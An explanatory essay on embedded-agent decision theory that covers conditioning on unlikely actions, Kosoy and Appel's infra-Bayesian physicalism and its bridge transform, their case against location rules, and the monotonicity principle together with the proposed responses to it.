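Conditioning on an action can give a foolish answer even when the action has nonzero probability. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent is confident that it will take the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would make it insane and have many other bad consequences. Consider a variation in which it might also go right in good health. The left path is worth 0.6, and the right path is worth 1 to a healthy agent and 0 to a damaged one. The agent gives probability 0.0009 to going right because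 of damage and 0.0001 to going right in good health. Conditional on going right, its chance of being healthy is 0.0001/0.001, so the right path seems worth only 0.1. The agent goes left, partly because of this low estimate.

As in sink or swim, the estimate stays the same however unlikely the action becomes, as long as the ratio of the two probabilities does not change. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning pushes an action's probability very close to zero. Uncertainty may not help in the proof-based version either. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, the misleading proof can still work for the case in which it does.

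Random exploration, which helped the swimmer on the shore, is less useful for a decision that comes only once.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also identifies an agent with a computation, but this agent does not assign probabilities to its own outputs. Infra-Bayesian reasoning uses sets of probability distributions. The agent judges each option by its highest expected loss across the set, where a lower loss is better. This lets it leave some questions entirely open, including what its own program will output.

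A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs output, including the agent's own program G, and about the state of the physical world. Different hypotheses may describe the world in different terms, such as particles or fields. A hypothesis can also link program outputs to physical states, for example if it includes the rule that a lamp is lit when a certain program prints 1.

Kosoy and Appel use these links to define when the world runs a program. If physics would look the same whatever the program printed, the world need not be running it. If we could read the program's output from the state of the world, the world must be running it. Between these extremes, the definition gives a probability. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program prints 1, and with probability 0.2 if it prints 0:

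| | Lit | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Program prints 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program prints 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shared by both rows | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The shared part adds up to 0.3, and there the lamp behaves the same way whatever the program prints. In the remaining 0.7, the lamp shows the output. The probability that the world is not running the program is therefore at most 0.3, and it could be lower because a closer look might reveal traces of the program that the lamp does not show.

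The general version of this calculation is the "bridge transform". It pairs each assignment of outputs with the set of assignments that are physically indistinguishable from it. We can apply it to the three-cell universe by letting G supply the memory's rule, so that m′ = G(l). If G returns 0 for a dark lamp, the lamp stays dark forever. We can then read G's output for a dark lamp from the history, but not its output for a lit one, so the first two policies in the earlier table belong to the same set. If G returns 1 for a dark lamp, the lamp lights at step 3, G receives the input "lit", and we can read both outputs from the history. The universe therefore runs different computations of G depending on what G returns.

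To evaluate a policy, the agent discards every possibility in which G departs from the policy on an input that G really receives. It then takes the worst expected loss among the remaining possibilities. This involves no division, so an action of probability zero does not make it undefined. But the agent must not be certain of its own behaviour beforehand. If it were, evaluating a different policy would discard every possibility, and the agent would treat that policy as leading to an ideal outcome, which the theory calls "Nirvana". The $10 bill would then look too good instead of worthless. Kosoy therefore thinks that an agent's alternatives have meaning only if it leaves its future behaviour open.

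The restriction to inputs that G really receives is a deliberate departure from UDT. If the agent conditioned on its whole policy, it would also be responsible for copies of itself that someone had given false memories. Kosoy and Appel consider this unfair, and argue that an agent cannot learn unless it trusts its memory.

### The case against location rules

In the Game of Life example, the laws took 60 bits and the rule for locating the camera took 400. Kosoy and Appel call such rules "bridge rules", and think that the rule for our universe is probably also longer than the laws of physics. They think this fits poorly with a prior that favours simplicity. We prefer short hypotheses because the world seems to have simple laws, but a hypothesis about one observer's data is long even when the laws are short. Before it has any data, the agent considers being a clump of dust in space about as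 plausible as being a robot.

A defender of Solomonoff induction can answer that the extra bits cause only a limited number of errors, but Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that acts may make far more than one error per bit. If the agent has to guess a password of n binary digits, the password adds only n bits to the description of the environment, but finding it can take about 2^n attempts, which is about a billion for 30 digits.

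They also argue that location rules give too much importance to what is simple for the observer. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera and every pixel goes black. A black image is easy to describe in pixels, so a hypothesis in which everything changes after the first black image needs few extra bits. Physically, a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of matter with no special importance, and a law that mentioned it would be very long. An agent with a location rule may therefore be very unsure what will happen under the towel, while a physicalist agent expects physics to continue unchanged.

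Evolution is another example. It explains why we exist, so our existence is evidence for it, and we can use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. An agent that takes its own existence for granted has nothing for such a theory to explain.

In a physicalist hypothesis, the agent is wherever the world runs G. The hypothesis needs no rule for locating the agent, and its world may contain no copies of the agent, one, or many. Hypotheses in which G probably runs influence the choice of policy more, because the policy makes no difference in a world that never runs G. Malign programs would also lose the advantage of a shorter location rule, though Kosoy and Appel do not think this makes manipulation impossible.

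AIXI's universal prior dominates every computable prior, but this doesn't show that AIXI can learn all this from experience, because the physicalist prior refers to the agent's own source code and AIXI has none. Kosoy and Appel argue more generally that a highly intelligent agent with a location rule would give physicalism a small prior probability and need a lot of data to learn it. A physicalist agent would likewise be slow to learn that it was separate from its world.

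### No outcome worse than nothing

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it is not. An agent that relies on it and judges by the worst case therefore can't prefer a world because a program is absent from it. Suppose a designer wants the agent to prefer an empty world to one that runs a simulation of someone suffering, and so gives the first a loss of 5 and the second a loss of 10. The agent can't rule out that the apparently empty world is running the simulation in some detail it has not noticed. It judges by the worst case, so it gives the empty world a loss of 10 as well and does not prefer it.

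Whatever losses the designer chooses, running more computations can never make a world worse in the agent's judgement. Kosoy and Appel call this rule the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and a green room, it has to rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and an additional copy never does harm. In the losses Kosoy and Appel construct for selfish agents, only the best-off copy counts.

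People can easily imagine lives and worlds that they consider worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest several ways to respond:

- Human beings may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so.
- The formalism may be wrong. They know a cheap way to remove the principle, but it spoils the rule that a more detailed description of the world should only add information, and they expect this to harm learning.
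- A preference for death may really be a belief that something better than the worst outcome might follow it.
- We may simply have to accept the principle.

A reader proposed that evolution gave people an overwhelming urge to avoid some kinds of suffering, and that a wish not to exist is a side effect. This would explain the preference without showing that it is mistaken. About a year after publication, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection, and wrote that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". According to a later note in the post, there do seem to be interesting ways to avoid it.

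The theory also lacks the results that would justify the objection to location rules. The original version covers only finite sets of states and a fixed number of steps. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that physicalist agents learn faster, and they considered their rule for evaluating policies tentative.

It is also unclear whether the world determines which programs it runs. If a hypothesis includes the claim that a certain program prints 0, the theory counts this as a fact that physics reveals, even if no machine has ever run the program. Which programs the world runs then seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel offer a partial reply. An agent that has learned the hypothesis is part of the world, so the world now contains a record of the program's output, and a second agent that knows this should agree that the fact is physically present.
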